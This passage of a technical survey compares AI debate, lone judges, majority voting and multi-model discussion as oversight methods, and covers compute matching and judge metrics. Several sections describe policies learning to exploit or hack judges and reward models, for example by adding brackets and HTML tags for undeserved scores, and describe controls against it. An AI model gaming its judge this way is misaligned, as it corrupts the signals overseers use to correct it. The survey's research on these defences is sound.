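Debate did far better than consultancy with the frozen judge. The single player in consultancy searched for the rare sets of cells that fooled the judge, and the opponent's two cells in debate made such sets much harder to use.

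The experimenters then kept retraining the judge on the cells that the players chose and the correct classes, and told it which class the player had named. Every procedure had the same selection budget of 1,296 judge evaluations per image. Most of debate's advantage disappeared. On the ordinary digits, consultancy reached 94.4% and the best form of debate 94.1%. On the whitened clothing images, consultancy reached 75.5% and the best form of debate 76.2%. Four-turn debate did worse than consultancy on both.

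In this setting, retraining the judge was simpler than adding an opponent and protected nearly as well. But retraining required correct labels, which developers would not have for the questions that matter most. They could retrain the judge on easier questions with known answers, but the judge might still make exploitable errors on harder ones.

The image game also leaves out much of what debate is supposed to offer, because the players revealed evidence without explaining it and the judge was a small image classifier that could not follow an argument. The results show that an opponent can protect a frozen judge without helping it reason, but they leave open whether arguments would help a judge that can understand them.

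Limiting the single player's search also protected the frozen judge. The more randomly the player chose among the available sets of cells, the more often it named the right class, almost without exception. Smaller updates could offer similar protection, which makes the missing lone-judge run at a lower learning rate more important.

Choosing cells entirely at random amounts to the averaging in the table's last column. It beat debate on three of the six sets of images and came within two points on the others, without an opponent or a retrained judge. It worked because most sets of cells contain some information about the image. Random lines from the hospital program would rarely include the flaw, so the judge would usually conclude that the program is safe, and averaging its verdicts would mostly repeat that mistake.

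## Discussion between models compared with voting over independent samples

In the image game, averaging the judge's verdicts over random cells often worked about as well as debate. The closest equivalent for language models is a majority vote, also called self-consistency. The developer samples several independent answers to the same question and keeps the most common one. This needs no judge or opponent, and one model can produce all the samples.

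Discussion with voting lets the models read each other's answers and revise their own before the vote. The procedure does not reward a model when another is wrong, so it provides no special incentive to look for errors. The models' vote decides the answer, so the procedure also does not test whether a weaker judge could follow their arguments.

Experiments on discussion can therefore show whether reading other models' arguments improves answers more than using the same computation to draw new samples, but not whether an opponent protects a judge from a policy that learns to exploit the judge. The comparison is relevant to debate, which also uses computation to produce arguments. Voting is also an alternative to debate as a source of training data, because a developer can train a policy to give the majority answer directly, without a judge.

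### Why a majority vote raises accuracy

Suppose a model reviews a program nine times, each time concluding that it is safe or unsafe. Each review has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least five reviews are right, and the chance of exactly k right reviews is:

C(9, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁹⁻ᵏ

Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k reviews out of nine. The chances of exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine correct reviews are 25.1%, 25.1%, 16.1%, 6.0% and 1.0%. They add up to 73%, so the vote is 13 percentage points more accurate than a single review. With 99 reviews, the majority would be correct about 98% of the time.

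Voting amplifies whichever answer the model gives most often. If each review were right 40% of the time, a majority vote over nine reviews would be right 27% of the time. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, as long as no wrong answer gets more.

The developer also has to know when two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters. But two reviews can both call the hospital program unsafe for different reasons, and a vote on the verdict would not show which reason is correct.

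### When the samples share an error

The calculation assumes that reviews are independent, but voting can lower accuracy if reviews tend to be wrong about the same programs. Suppose half the programs are easy, and each review of them is right 90% of the time. The other half contain a misleading feature, and each review of them is right only 30% of the time. The average accuracy of a single review is still 60%. A majority vote over nine reviews is right on 99.9% of the easy programs but only 10% of the misleading ones, so overall accuracy falls to 55%.

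Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, describe the effect of shared errors with an effective number of samples. If n is the number of samples and ρ is the correlation between any two votes, then:

effective samples = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

With ρ at 0.3, nine samples are worth about 2.6 independent ones, and no number of samples can be worth more than 3.3.

In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) sampled three answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 300 questions that required combining several facts. All three samples agreed on 127 questions, but the shared answer was right only 52% of the time, and voting could not correct the errors.

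Hu and colleagues also had two copies of the model criticise each other's answers before a moderator gave a final answer. On the 127 questions, this corrected 17 wrong votes and made 18 right ones wrong. Discussion helped more on the 74 questions where all three samples differed, correcting 16 wrong votes and making 2 right ones wrong. Hu and colleagues state that the samples had agreed on a wrong answer in 66% of the cases where discussion helped, but this figure includes questions on which only two of the three samples agreed. Their breakdown shows that all three had agreed in 17 of 47 cases, or 36%.

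### Discussion and voting with the same models

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared several forms of discussion among five copies of a model with a vote over the copies' first answers. They used seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single answer was right 72.1% of the time on average, the best form of discussion 73.8%, and the vote 76.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Voting also used fewer model calls, because it stopped after the first answers.

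With Qwen, voting's lead comes entirely from arithmetic. Voting was right on 99% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 76% for the form of discussion that did best overall. Averaged over the other six sets, discussion scored 73.4% and voting 73.2%. With Llama, voting still leads by more than two points when arithmetic is excluded.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared discussion with voting over the same number of answers, testing 23 small open models on mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. Three copies of a model discussed each question for three rounds, producing nine answers, and the control was a vote over nine independent samples. Average accuracy rose from 80.4% for a single answer to 84.4% with discussion and 84.8% with voting. Discussion and voting differed significantly only on common-sense questions, where voting led by 2.3 points.

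Ferreira and colleagues also tested whether discussion works better among different models, whose errors should overlap less. Across 80 teams of three different models, discussion scored 88.4%, while a vote over nine samples from the same models scored 89.4%. Discussion did significantly better only when certain four-model teams answered general-knowledge questions. Otherwise, a vote was enough to get the benefit of combining different models.

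The same study found a technical fault that can make discussion look worse than it is. Each round makes the transcript longer, and long transcripts sometimes left no room for an answer. The models then returned nothing, which the scoring software counted as wrong. In one comparison, discussion trailed voting by 1.84 points before Ferreira and colleagues fixed this and by 0.06 points afterwards. Other studies that report losses for discussion may have the same fault.

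### Why reading other answers may not help

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model of how beliefs change. Suppose an agent's belief consists of ten units, six on the right answer and four on a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It then reads five answers and adds one unit to the matching side of its belief for each. If the other agents are also right 60% of the time, it reads three right answers and two wrong ones on average. It then has nine units on the right answer and six on the wrong one, so it still gives the right answer 60% of the time.

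In any one discussion, the agent's belief might move to 67% after it reads four right answers, or to 53% after it reads two. Its expected belief does not change, so the sequence of beliefs is a martingale. On this account, discussion does not improve beliefs on average, and the benefit comes from the vote.

The result follows from assuming that agents count answers without judging the reasoning behind them. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for what an agent concludes from examining the arguments. Suppose examining them adds five more units of belief, four of them on the right answer. The agent then has 13 of its 20 units on the right answer, and its accuracy rises to 65%. If a wrong argument persuades the agent instead, its accuracy falls.

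Ferreira and colleagues found some evidence that models do examine arguments. In their discussions, 7.6% of individual answers changed from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. Liu and colleagues expect such diminishing returns because each new round changes an established belief less. The agents also read increasingly similar text, and their votes become more correlated.

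Choi and colleagues tried to make discussion correct more errors than it introduced. When they made agents keep any right answer they found, Qwen's average accuracy rose to more than 82%, but this method requires knowing which answers are right. A practical version, in which agents were more likely to keep or adopt the majority answer, reached only about 76%, no better than an ordinary vote.

### Revising answers in isolation

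Discussion also gives each model a chance to reconsider its answer, which it could do without reading the other models' answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) isolated the effect of reconsidering by having ten copies of a model revise their own answers twice before voting. In the discussion condition, each copy also read the other nine copies' answers. Another control replaced those answers with solutions to unrelated problems.

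They used school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers and difficult university-level multiple-choice questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task and model | One answer | Discussion | Unrelated solutions | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Mathematics, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
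| University, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| University, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| University, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Revising without discussion beat discussion in every row. In the four rows for Qwen and Ministral, discussion was significantly worse than the best control, while the differences for Llama could be due to chance. The single answer involved neither revision nor voting, so the large gains over it in mathematics do not show how much revision contributed by itself.

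Discussion failed in different ways for Ministral and Qwen. Ministral abandoned 70% of its correct mathematics answers after reading the other answers. Qwen corrected 18.8% of its wrong mathematics answers and abandoned only 6.9% of its right ones, but the group still did worse than copies revising alone. On average, 83.5% of Qwen's copies agreed after discussion, compared with 73.0% after revising alone. Individual copies can improve while the vote becomes less useful, because the copies increasingly make the same mistakes.

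The setup may have disadvantaged discussion. Bertalanič and Fortuna showed the models at most 140 tokens of each other's reasoning and listed the most confident answers first. Longer arguments might have given the models more to check.

### Reading uses up space for reasoning

Nguyen and colleagues study the case in which everything a model reads and writes must fit in a fixed number of tokens. If a model has 2,000 tokens, the question and instructions use 200, and each message from another model uses 300, a model working alone has 1,800 tokens for reasoning, as does each sample in a vote, however many samples there are. In a discussion among five models, each model has to read four messages and has only 600 tokens left.

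The study tested five models on four tasks with different limits and group sizes. Voting matched or beat discussion in 93% of the 980 combinations, but some of those differences were very small. Voting was significantly better in 57% of combinations and discussion in 0.5%, while the remaining 42.5% showed no clear difference.

Voting's lead over discussion depends heavily on the token limit. At 1,200 tokens, voting led by 42 points, or by 13.7 after excluding cases where discussion left almost no room to reason. At 6,000 tokens, it led by less than one point. With Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics, Nguyen and colleagues found no clear difference up to 32,000 tokens. With a large enough limit, reading other answers no longer reduces accuracy by crowding out reasoning, but it still uses tokens and rarely seems to help.

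### A contrary result at ten calls

*MADIAVE* (Huang and Caragea, 2025) found that discussion did better than voting at identifying product features from photographs and short descriptions. Two copies of GPT-4o discussed each product for five rounds, making ten calls in total, and the control was a vote over ten independent samples. Accuracy was 85.7% for one answer, 86.7% for the vote and 87.9% for discussion.

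The scores behind the 87.9%, however, match the best that discussion reached in each of the five product categories after any number of rounds, not its results after five. Choosing the best round afterwards gives discussion an advantage that the vote did not have. In the study's separate results for each number of rounds, overall accuracy after five is 86.8%, but the scores for the individual categories imply 87.2%. Discussion's lead at ten calls was therefore between 0.1 and 0.5 points.

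Two rounds of discussion did better, scoring 87.4% with only four calls. This is 0.7 points more than the vote over ten samples, or about 12 of the 1,610 products. The gain may be real, because one copy can point out a visual detail that the other missed. But it is small, and choosing two rounds after seeing the results favours discussion.

Methods that make the same number of model calls can also use different numbers of tokens. Suppose a product description and photograph take up 500 tokens and each answer takes 100. Ten independent samples use 6,000 tokens. A discussion between two models over five rounds also makes ten calls, but the input to each of the last eight includes two earlier answers, which brings the total to 7,600. Huang and Caragea acknowledge that discussion uses more tokens, but they match calls because they consider tokens difficult to equalise.

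Discussion uses more tokens, and the difference grows with the size of the group. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's study, discussion and revising alone used the same number of calls, but discussion used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly for reading. Ferreira and colleagues nearly matched the number of tokens the models wrote, but discussion still used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long.

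Discussion can use far more tokens than voting even when both have the same limit. Hu and colleagues allowed each procedure up to 960 tokens per question. On questions that combined several facts, a typical vote used 26 to 117 tokens, depending on the model, while a typical discussion used 422 to 518. With Llama, discussion scored 3.4 points higher than voting, but with Ministral it scored 2 points lower. Discussion's small gain with Llama may therefore come from writing more, and a fair test would let voting use its remaining tokens for more or longer samples.

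### Training on discussions

A developer can avoid running a discussion or a vote on every question by distilling the results into one model. If discussions produce better training data than votes, discussion could be worthwhile even when the two methods are equally accurate when used to answer questions directly.

*Debate, Train, Evolve* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model on transcripts of discussions in which models are prompted to criticise and refine their reasoning. The training does not use correct answers. Across six open models, the paper reports average accuracy gains of 8.92% on a difficult set of school mathematics problems and 5.8% on other tasks. These gains show that a model can learn from model-generated text, but not that the discussion was necessary. A matched control would be to train the same model on independent solutions that reached the majority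 answer.

Liu and colleagues instead train a model to take part in discussions. For each mathematics problem, the model writes eight solutions. The training software picks two of them, either at random or by taking one solution for each of the two most common answers. The model reads these two and writes four or eight more. Training rewards both the first and the later solutions for matching the known correct answer, so this is a form of RLVR.

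Liu and colleagues report better accuracy both in discussion and when the model answers alone. They mainly compare their model with one trained by ordinary RLVR, and use voting only as a baseline when testing the trained models. The main comparison therefore cannot show whether discussions are better training data than voted answers. The later solutions also add training examples, so a fair comparison would give the ordinary model the same number of extra solutions.

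*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) uses transcripts in a way that is closer to oversight. Copies of a strong model debate a question, and a weak model learns to predict the correct answer given the arguments as additional context. The weak model then labels new questions, and the strong model trains on those labels. The debate is used only to improve the weak supervisor, so the strong model never learns to imitate the debate. Lang and colleagues report that this improved the strong model's results, and that combining several weak models made the labels more reliable. To separate the effect of the arguments from that of the extra samples, an experimenter could show the weak model the strong model's majority answer instead of a debate.

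### Training directly on votes

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model without discussion or correct answers. The model answers each question many times, and each answer earns a reward if it matches the most common one. The paper reports large gains on competition mathematics, and the trained models became more accurate than a vote over the original model's samples. Improvement from training without correct answers is therefore not enough to show that discussion or an opponent contributed.

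In the earlier example of easy and misleading programs, training the model to always give its majority answer would raise accuracy from 90% to 100% on the easy half and lower it from 30% to zero on the misleading half. Overall accuracy would drop from 60% to 50%, even though the model's samples would always agree. In practice, the outcome could be better, because what the model learns from easy programs may also help it with misleading ones.

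The reward can be just as high if that does not happen. A model that misses the public backup in every review of the hospital program earns the full reward for calling the program safe. Training on discussions that end in agreement has the same weakness when all the models miss the backup. A critic rewarded for finding the backup would have a reason to disagree.

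## Designing the comparison and matching compute

Rewarding a critic for finding errors uses extra computation, and the experiments so far do not show whether this is the best use of it. Most of them changed several things at once when they added an opponent. A cleaner experiment would train copies of one model on the same questions and change one part of the procedure at a time, with each version of the procedure as one arm of the experiment.

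### The arms and what they test

The table lists nine arms, each with its comparison arm and the claimed benefit that the comparison tests. The last column covers training runs published by October 2026.

| Arm | Compare with | Benefit tested | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone judge | – | Baseline | Kenton and colleagues |
| Lone judge with more votes or a longer check | Lone judge | Extra computation | None found that match the cost of a critic |
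| Frozen critic | Lone judge with a longer check | A specific objection | Preliminary, no figures |
| Critic rewarded for correct assessments | Frozen critic | A critic that keeps up with the policy | None found in this form |
| Adversarial critic | Critic rewarded for correct assessments | A contest | Kenton and colleagues |
| Adversarial critic with rebuttal | Adversarial critic | A chance to reply | Kenton and colleagues |
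| Imitation of amplified answers | Lone judge | Splitting the question | Algorithmic tasks only |
| Imitation plus approval | Imitation alone | A reward beyond imitation | None found |
| Combined procedure | Imitation plus approval | A reward from debate | None found |

The six arms without amplification should share one frozen judge. The frozen critic should be a copy of the starting model, with the same prompt and word limit as the trained critics, so that only the training differs. Kenton and colleagues describe theirs as "frozen API critics", which suggests separate models accessed through a paid service. If so, their result may reflect the choice of critic as well as the lack of training.

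The critic rewarded for correct assessments earns as much for confirming a right answer as for exposing a wrong one, so training it requires knowing which answers are right. *RLAC* (2025) describes a related method that gets this information from an outside check. The critic names a requirement that the policy's output probably violates, an external validator tests that one requirement, and the result trains both models. For the hospital program, the critic might claim that outsiders can open the nightly backup, and the validator would try to open it. A false claim then fails as long as the validator is reliable. But this critic still looks only for failures, so the method does not separate rewarding accuracy from making the critic compete with the policy.

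An experimenter could instead give the critic the correct answers during training and treat the result as an upper bound. If an adversarial critic without those answers did equally well, the contest would be a good substitute for known answers. If it did much worse, the experimenter would next check whether the critic was missing errors or inventing them.

Imitating amplified answers differs from training with a lone judge in two ways, because the policy copies answers instead of earning rewards and the supervisor splits the question. Training another model to imitate the supervisor's unaided answers would isolate the effect of splitting. *Synthesizing amplification and debate* uses Amp(M), the human working with the model's help, to judge debates. The approval arm should use the same judge, with Amp(M) rating one answer at a time. It should also give Amp(M) a second argument of the same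 length, written without any reward for beating the first. Otherwise, the debate arm might do better only because Amp(M) has more to read.

Few groups have the resources to run all nine arms. The most useful small experiment would compare a lone judge, a frozen critic and an adversarial critic, all with the same learning rate. Elasky and colleagues also suggest training the critic as a next step, because its opening statement produced most of the benefit in their experiments.

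### Cheaper ways to protect the judge

A lower learning rate is the cheapest control, since debate training by Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the rate they used with a lone judge. Another is to penalise the policy for drifting away from the starting model. Let r be the judge's reward for an answer, p the probability that the current policy gives that answer, and p₀ the probability that the starting model would have given it. The policy then trains on:

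adjusted reward = r − β × ln(p / p₀)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become 100 times more likely to give an answer than the starting model was, the logarithm of that ratio is 4.6, and with β at 0.05 the penalty subtracts 0.23 from the reward. A trick that raises the judge's score by only 0.1 would then lower the total reward if it required that much drift. The penalty also discourages large improvements, so the experimenter has to try several values of β.

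There is some evidence that such controls work without an opponent. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small language model scored answers to school mathematics problems from 1 to 5. Although this judge was given the correct answer, the policy still learned to get undeserved high scores by adding brackets and HTML tags. The worst of this was prevented both by a drift penalty and by gradient regularisation, which steers training away from points where small changes to the model would sharply change the reward. Gradient regularisation gave the better final accuracy, and a weaker judge with it achieved the same result as a stronger judge without it. According to the paper, however, gradient regularisation could cause reward hacking with some reward functions.

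That experiment had no debate arm, and judging is much easier when the judge can see the correct answer. Still, it shows that researchers who compare debate with a lone judge and no penalty may credit the opponent with a benefit that a penalty could also provide. The experimenter should use the same penalty in both arms. Otherwise, a difference between them could come from either the penalty or the opponent.

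The evidence on retraining the judge is mixed. Retraining removed most of debate's advantage in the image game, where the judge kept learning from correct labels. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tested retraining in clinical counselling and creative writing, using a reward model that predicts which response people would prefer. The researchers retrained the reward model on the bad habits they had found, but the policy still hacked it. The original reward model was right on 78.48% of test cases and the retrained one on 78.61%, so accuracy on a fixed test gave little indication of how well either would resist hacking during training.

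The same paper proposes another control, which detects bad habits as the policy trains and penalizes them. This kept training useful for longer and produced better responses than the reward model alone. The control adapts to the policy, as a trained critic does, but no model is rewarded for another's failure. However, it can act only after a habit has appeared in the policy's responses, and a judge has to check every response for the penalized habits. It would be a stronger control for debate than a fixed reward model.

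### What one training example costs

To compare these arms fairly, the experimenter needs a common unit of cost. Processing a token takes a number of operations roughly proportional to the model's size, and training on a token takes about three times as many as reading or writing it. For one game, from the question to the verdict, this gives:

cost = N_g × T_g + N_c × T_c + N_s × T_s + v × N_j × T_j + 3 × N_u × T_u

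Here N is a model's size and T is the number of tokens it processes. The subscripts g, c, s and j stand for the generator, the critic, the copies that answer sub-questions, and the judge. The number of votes is v. The last term covers the update, in which a model of size N_u trains on T_u tokens. If a model uses only part of its network for each token, N counts only that part.

The following numbers are illustrative. The policy has 30 billion parameters and the frozen judge has 3 billion. One unit of compute is the amount a model with one billion parameters uses to process a thousand tokens.

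With a lone judge, the generator processes 4,000 tokens, and the judge casts eight votes of 2,000 tokens each. Adding an adversarial critic requires processing another 4,000 tokens and lengthens each vote to 2,500 tokens. Each game trains either the answer or the critique, as in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, and here the update covers 4,000 tokens in both cases.

In the combined procedure, a two-argument debate needs five calls to Amp(M). Suppose a model the size of the policy stands in for the human, and in each call it processes 2,000 tokens and asks three sub-questions at 2,000 tokens each. The update covers the two arguments and the six replies that helped produce them, or 16,000 tokens. These counts leave out the catastrophe penalty, which would need further calls.

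| Part of the cost | Lone judge | Adversarial critic | Combined procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 120 | 120 | 60 |
| Objection | 0 | 120 | 60 |
| Sub-questions | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Judging and stopping decisions | 48 | 60 | 180 |
| Update | 360 | 360 | 1,440 |
| Total | 528 | 660 | 2,640 |

The critic adds 132 units to each game. With that much extra compute, the lone judge could cast 22 more votes, for a total of 30, or spend almost four times as many tokens on each of its eight votes. Both versions are worth running, because more votes average out random mistakes, while longer reasoning gives a judge that keeps overlooking the backup a chance to notice it.

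Matching the number of judgments costs little when the judge is a small model. In Arcadia Alignment's best-of-n experiments, writing the answers, critiques and rebuttals cost about $500 per question, while judging them cost about $3. When Kenton and colleagues tested judging solutions in pairs, they matched the number of judgments by giving the lone judge seven votes instead of eight.

### Four ways to match the arms

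Suppose the lone-judge arm trains on 100,000 games. The experimenter could give the other arms the same number of training steps, the same number of solutions to train on, or the same total number of operations. The table shows how many solutions each arm would train on and how much compute it would use, in millions of units. In these calculations, each step uses the same number of games in every arm, and both arguments in the combined procedure count as solutions.

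| Matched on | Lone judge | Adversarial critic | Combined procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 100,000 for 52.8 | 50,000 for 66 | 200,000 for 264 |
| Solutions | 100,000 for 52.8 | 100,000 for 132 | 100,000 for 132 |
| Operations | 100,000 for 52.8 | 40,000 for 52.8 | 40,000 for 52.8 |

Matching the arms on training steps is easy, but the results are hard to interpret. The adversarial arm uses 25% more computation yet trains on half as many solutions, so if its policy hacks the judge less, that may only be because it had fewer solutions from which to learn how.

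Matching on solutions removes that explanation, so it is the best choice for testing whether an opponent improves the reward itself. However, the adversarial arm then uses two and a half times as much compute as the lone judge, and the policies do not change at the same speed unless the learning rates match. An experimenter can check this by plotting accuracy against how far each policy has drifted from the starting model.

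Matching on operations shows developers which method produces the best policy for a given amount of computation. The lone judge then trains on two and a half times as many solutions, so the critic has to make each solution much more informative to compensate. The extra training may not help, though, if it mostly teaches the policy to fool the lone judge. Matching on operations also doesn't account for time and memory, which can differ between two methods with the same total.

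The fourth option is to match on human judgments, which may be the scarcest resource when people supervise the training. With 1,000 judgments, a person could decide 1,000 games in either the lone-judge or the adversarial arm. If the person made all five decisions in each debate of the combined procedure, 1,000 judgments would cover only 200 debates. A model trained to imitate the person could take over most of this work, but the judgments used to train it would also count toward the total.

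Human judgments also take different amounts of time. A critique of the hospital program might add a minute of reading but save an hour by pointing to the public folder. Writing an argument with a model's help usually takes longer than choosing a winner. The experimenter should therefore record the minutes spent as well as the number of judgments.

### Curves instead of single points

The best arm can depend on the compute budget. Suppose that after 20 million units the lone-judge policy is right 72% of the time and the debate policy 68%. By 80 million units, the lone-judge policy has learned to exploit the judge and fallen to 60%, while the debate policy has reached 74%. Stopping the experiment at 20 million units would therefore favour the arm that does worse at 80 million.

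A curve also shows whether a control changes how accuracy develops during training or just raises the policy's starting accuracy. Arcadia Alignment plotted such curves by selecting the best of up to 20 answers. Giving the policy more thinking tokens raised its accuracy on all three tasks, but on two of them accuracy still fell as selection became stronger. Accuracy also began to fall on some of the curves with a critic at the strongest selection, so the critic may only have delayed judge hacking. A larger budget would show whether accuracy keeps falling.

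The experimenter should choose the budgets before seeing the results and report accuracy at each one, rather than picking each arm's best point afterwards. Training should continue well after the reward levels off, because the lone judge's weakness appears late.

### Counting the effort of tuning

The formula covers one game in a run that works. Before that run, researchers try prompts, learning rates and word limits, and discard many of the results. If an arm needs k trial runs before its final runs, its full cost is:

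full cost = k × cost of a trial run + cost of the final runs + researchers' time

In the experiment with the Qwen policy, each training step used 512 debates and cost about $2.50, so a run of 100 steps cost about $250. At that price, three final runs for each of nine arms would cost $6,750, and ten trial runs for each arm would add $22,500. Most of the budget would therefore go to trial runs, which don't appear in the results. The amplification arms would probably cost more.

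Uneven tuning can determine the result of the comparison. Kenton and colleagues had to find a word limit that stopped the critic from dominating, and Elasky and colleagues found that a simpler judge prompt roughly halved debate's lead over consultancy for one pair of models. An experimenter who stops tuning an arm as soon as it does well will tend to favour whichever arm got the most attention.

But early failures of debate may also come from too little effort. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, argues that debate needs the same investment as its rivals before anyone can expect competitive results. It adds that debate may take far more human effort and computation, and that it is unclear how to choose between two wrong answers in a way that improves the model. A small laboratory may therefore be unable to tell whether debate failed because the method is bad or because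 it needed more development.

A reasonable rule is to give every arm the same tuning budget, in computation and working hours, and to publish each trial's results. Readers could then see whether debate needs ten trials to match what a drift penalty achieves in two. If one arm has more settings to adjust, an equal budget leaves some of them untested, but a developer would face the same problem.

The researchers should also tune with signals that a developer could see without knowing the correct answers. One such signal is a critic that wins almost every game, which is a warning sign. They should not choose a word limit because it gives the highest accuracy on the real task, since measuring that accuracy requires the correct answers. If tuning needs known answers, those should come from a separate set of easier questions, and every arm should use the same set.

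### Training cost and cost in use

Hubinger distinguishes between how competitive a method is to train and how well the finished system performs. The compute used to run the system needs a separate figure, because a training procedure that uses a lot of compute can produce a model that uses little. Kenton and colleagues plan to use only the generator's first answer after training, so the critic and judge add no compute per answer. Compute per answer would still rise if training taught the policy to write longer answers.

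They also suggest that a developer who worries about a misbehaving model could train the models for debate and then sometimes run the full debate in deployment. With the illustrative numbers, an answer takes 120 units of compute, and a critique with a verdict adds 180. Debating 5% of the answers would raise the average to 129 units per answer, and debating all of them would raise it to 300.

Distillation moves costs from use to training in the same way. Let F be the extra cost of distillation, including the cost of producing the answers to imitate. Let a be the cost of one amplified answer and m the cost of one answer from the distilled model. Without distillation, n queries cost n × a. With distillation, they cost F + n × m. The two totals are equal when:

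n = F / (a − m)

Beyond that number of queries, distillation is cheaper. If m is as large as a, it never repays its cost.

In the illustrative setup, one call to Amp(M) uses 240 units, with 60 for the stand-in for the human and 180 for the sub-questions. A distilled answer of 2,000 tokens uses 60, which is 180 fewer. Producing 50,000 amplified answers takes 12 million units, and training on each of them once takes another 9 million. F is therefore 21 million, and distillation breaks even after 21 million / 180, or about 117,000 queries. If the model has to train on every answer ten times, F rises to 102 million and the break-even point to about 567,000 queries. F should also include trial runs.

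This assumes that the distilled model is as accurate as Amp(M), which it usually will not be. If it makes a fraction d more errors, and each error costs L units, then:

n = F / (a − m − d × L)

If the error rate rises by two percentage points and each error costs 5,000 units, the saving per query falls from 180 units to 80, and the break-even point rises from 117,000 queries to about 263,000. If each error costs 9,000 units, the extra errors cancel the saving. A missed flaw in the hospital program could easily cost more than that, so the developer might keep using the slower process for such questions and distil only the routine ones.

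The calculation works for any slow process, including a majority vote or the discussions that Srivastava and colleagues use as training data. It can also compare using an opponent during training with using one after deployment. For the same number of solutions, adversarial training takes 79.2 million more units of compute than training with a lone judge. Running a critic and judge on every answer after deployment takes 180 units per query, so adversarial training uses less compute overall after 440,000 queries. This assumes that both methods give equally reliable answers, which no experiment has tested.

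Each round of amplification and distillation adds to the training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes how AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, alternated between searching for better moves and learning to predict what the search would find. It stopped improving after 40 days, when the model could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the search. The article suggests that language models might improve in a similar way without using extra compute once deployed. A developer should recalculate the break-even point for each round, since later rounds may use as much compute as earlier ones but improve the model less.

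## Measuring accuracy and robustness

The break-even calculations are only useful if the experimenter knows how reliable each method's answers are. Measuring that reliability requires choosing which outcomes to record, testing whether the results hold under difficult conditions, and collecting enough answers and training runs.

### Outcomes to record

The main outcome is policy accuracy on questions the model did not see in training. The experimenter should measure it with no judge or opponent present, because that is how a developer would use a distilled model. In the combined procedure, the experimenter should score M's own answers separately from Amp(M)'s. If Amp(M) reviews 85% of programs correctly and M alone reviews 70% correctly, the procedure is much better for reviewing programs slowly with Amp(M) than for training M to review them quickly.

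The test prompt also matters because a model might work more carefully when it expects an opponent. Kenton and colleagues include a prompt that warns the generator that an opponent will look for any possible error in its solution. The experimenter should also ask the questions without this warning.

They also score only the final answer, which makes the judge's task harder. When a critic finds a flaw in the reasoning, the answer may still be right, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself. Kenton and colleagues concede that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage. Checking the full reasoning in a sample of answers would show how often the policy reaches a right answer through flawed reasoning.

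Experimenters should report separately how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it rejects wrong ones, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of error changed. On the three pairs of models where debate beat consultancy, Elasky and colleagues found that debate cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. The share of right answers the judge rejected hardly changed.

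A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of the answers it considers 80% likely to be right, about 80% are right. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people's average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 24 percentage points after they had questioned a consultant and by 10 after a debate. A calibrated judge can still be useless for training. If half of all answers are right, a judge that gives every answer a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, but it rewards right and wrong answers equally.

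### How macro-F1 can mislead

Macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for right and wrong answers, depends on how often the judge labels answers "correct", even when it is guessing. Suppose 100 of 200 answers are right. A judge that guesses "correct" half the time accepts 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so both F1 scores and macro-F1 are 0.50.

Another judge guesses "correct" 90% of the time, accepting 90 right answers and 90 wrong ones. Its F1 is 0.64 (180/280) for right answers and 0.17 (20/120) for wrong ones. Its macro-F1 is about 0.40, although both judges are right half the time.

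The commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* who wanted adversarial tests raised this problem, because judges tend to say "correct" more often after consultancy than after debate. The researchers checked how much it mattered for the larger Qwen pair on programming, where the judge accepted 79.0% of answers after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Accepting answers at random at those rates would give macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487, so the difference in acceptance rates explains only about one point of debate's 14-point lead.

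To avoid this problem, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (*Balanced Accuracy*, 2025) recommend using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. It is 50% for both guessing judges, whatever the mix of answers. Youden's J is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, which is also the average extra reward a right answer earns over a wrong one. The two measures rank judges in the same order, because J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1.

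One of their examples has 1,000 responses, of which 83 break a safety rule. One judge catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the other responses. A second catches 57% and clears 92%. The second judge scores higher on macro-F1 (0.71 against 0.68) and ordinary accuracy (90% against 85%), but the first scores higher on balanced accuracy (81% against 75%).

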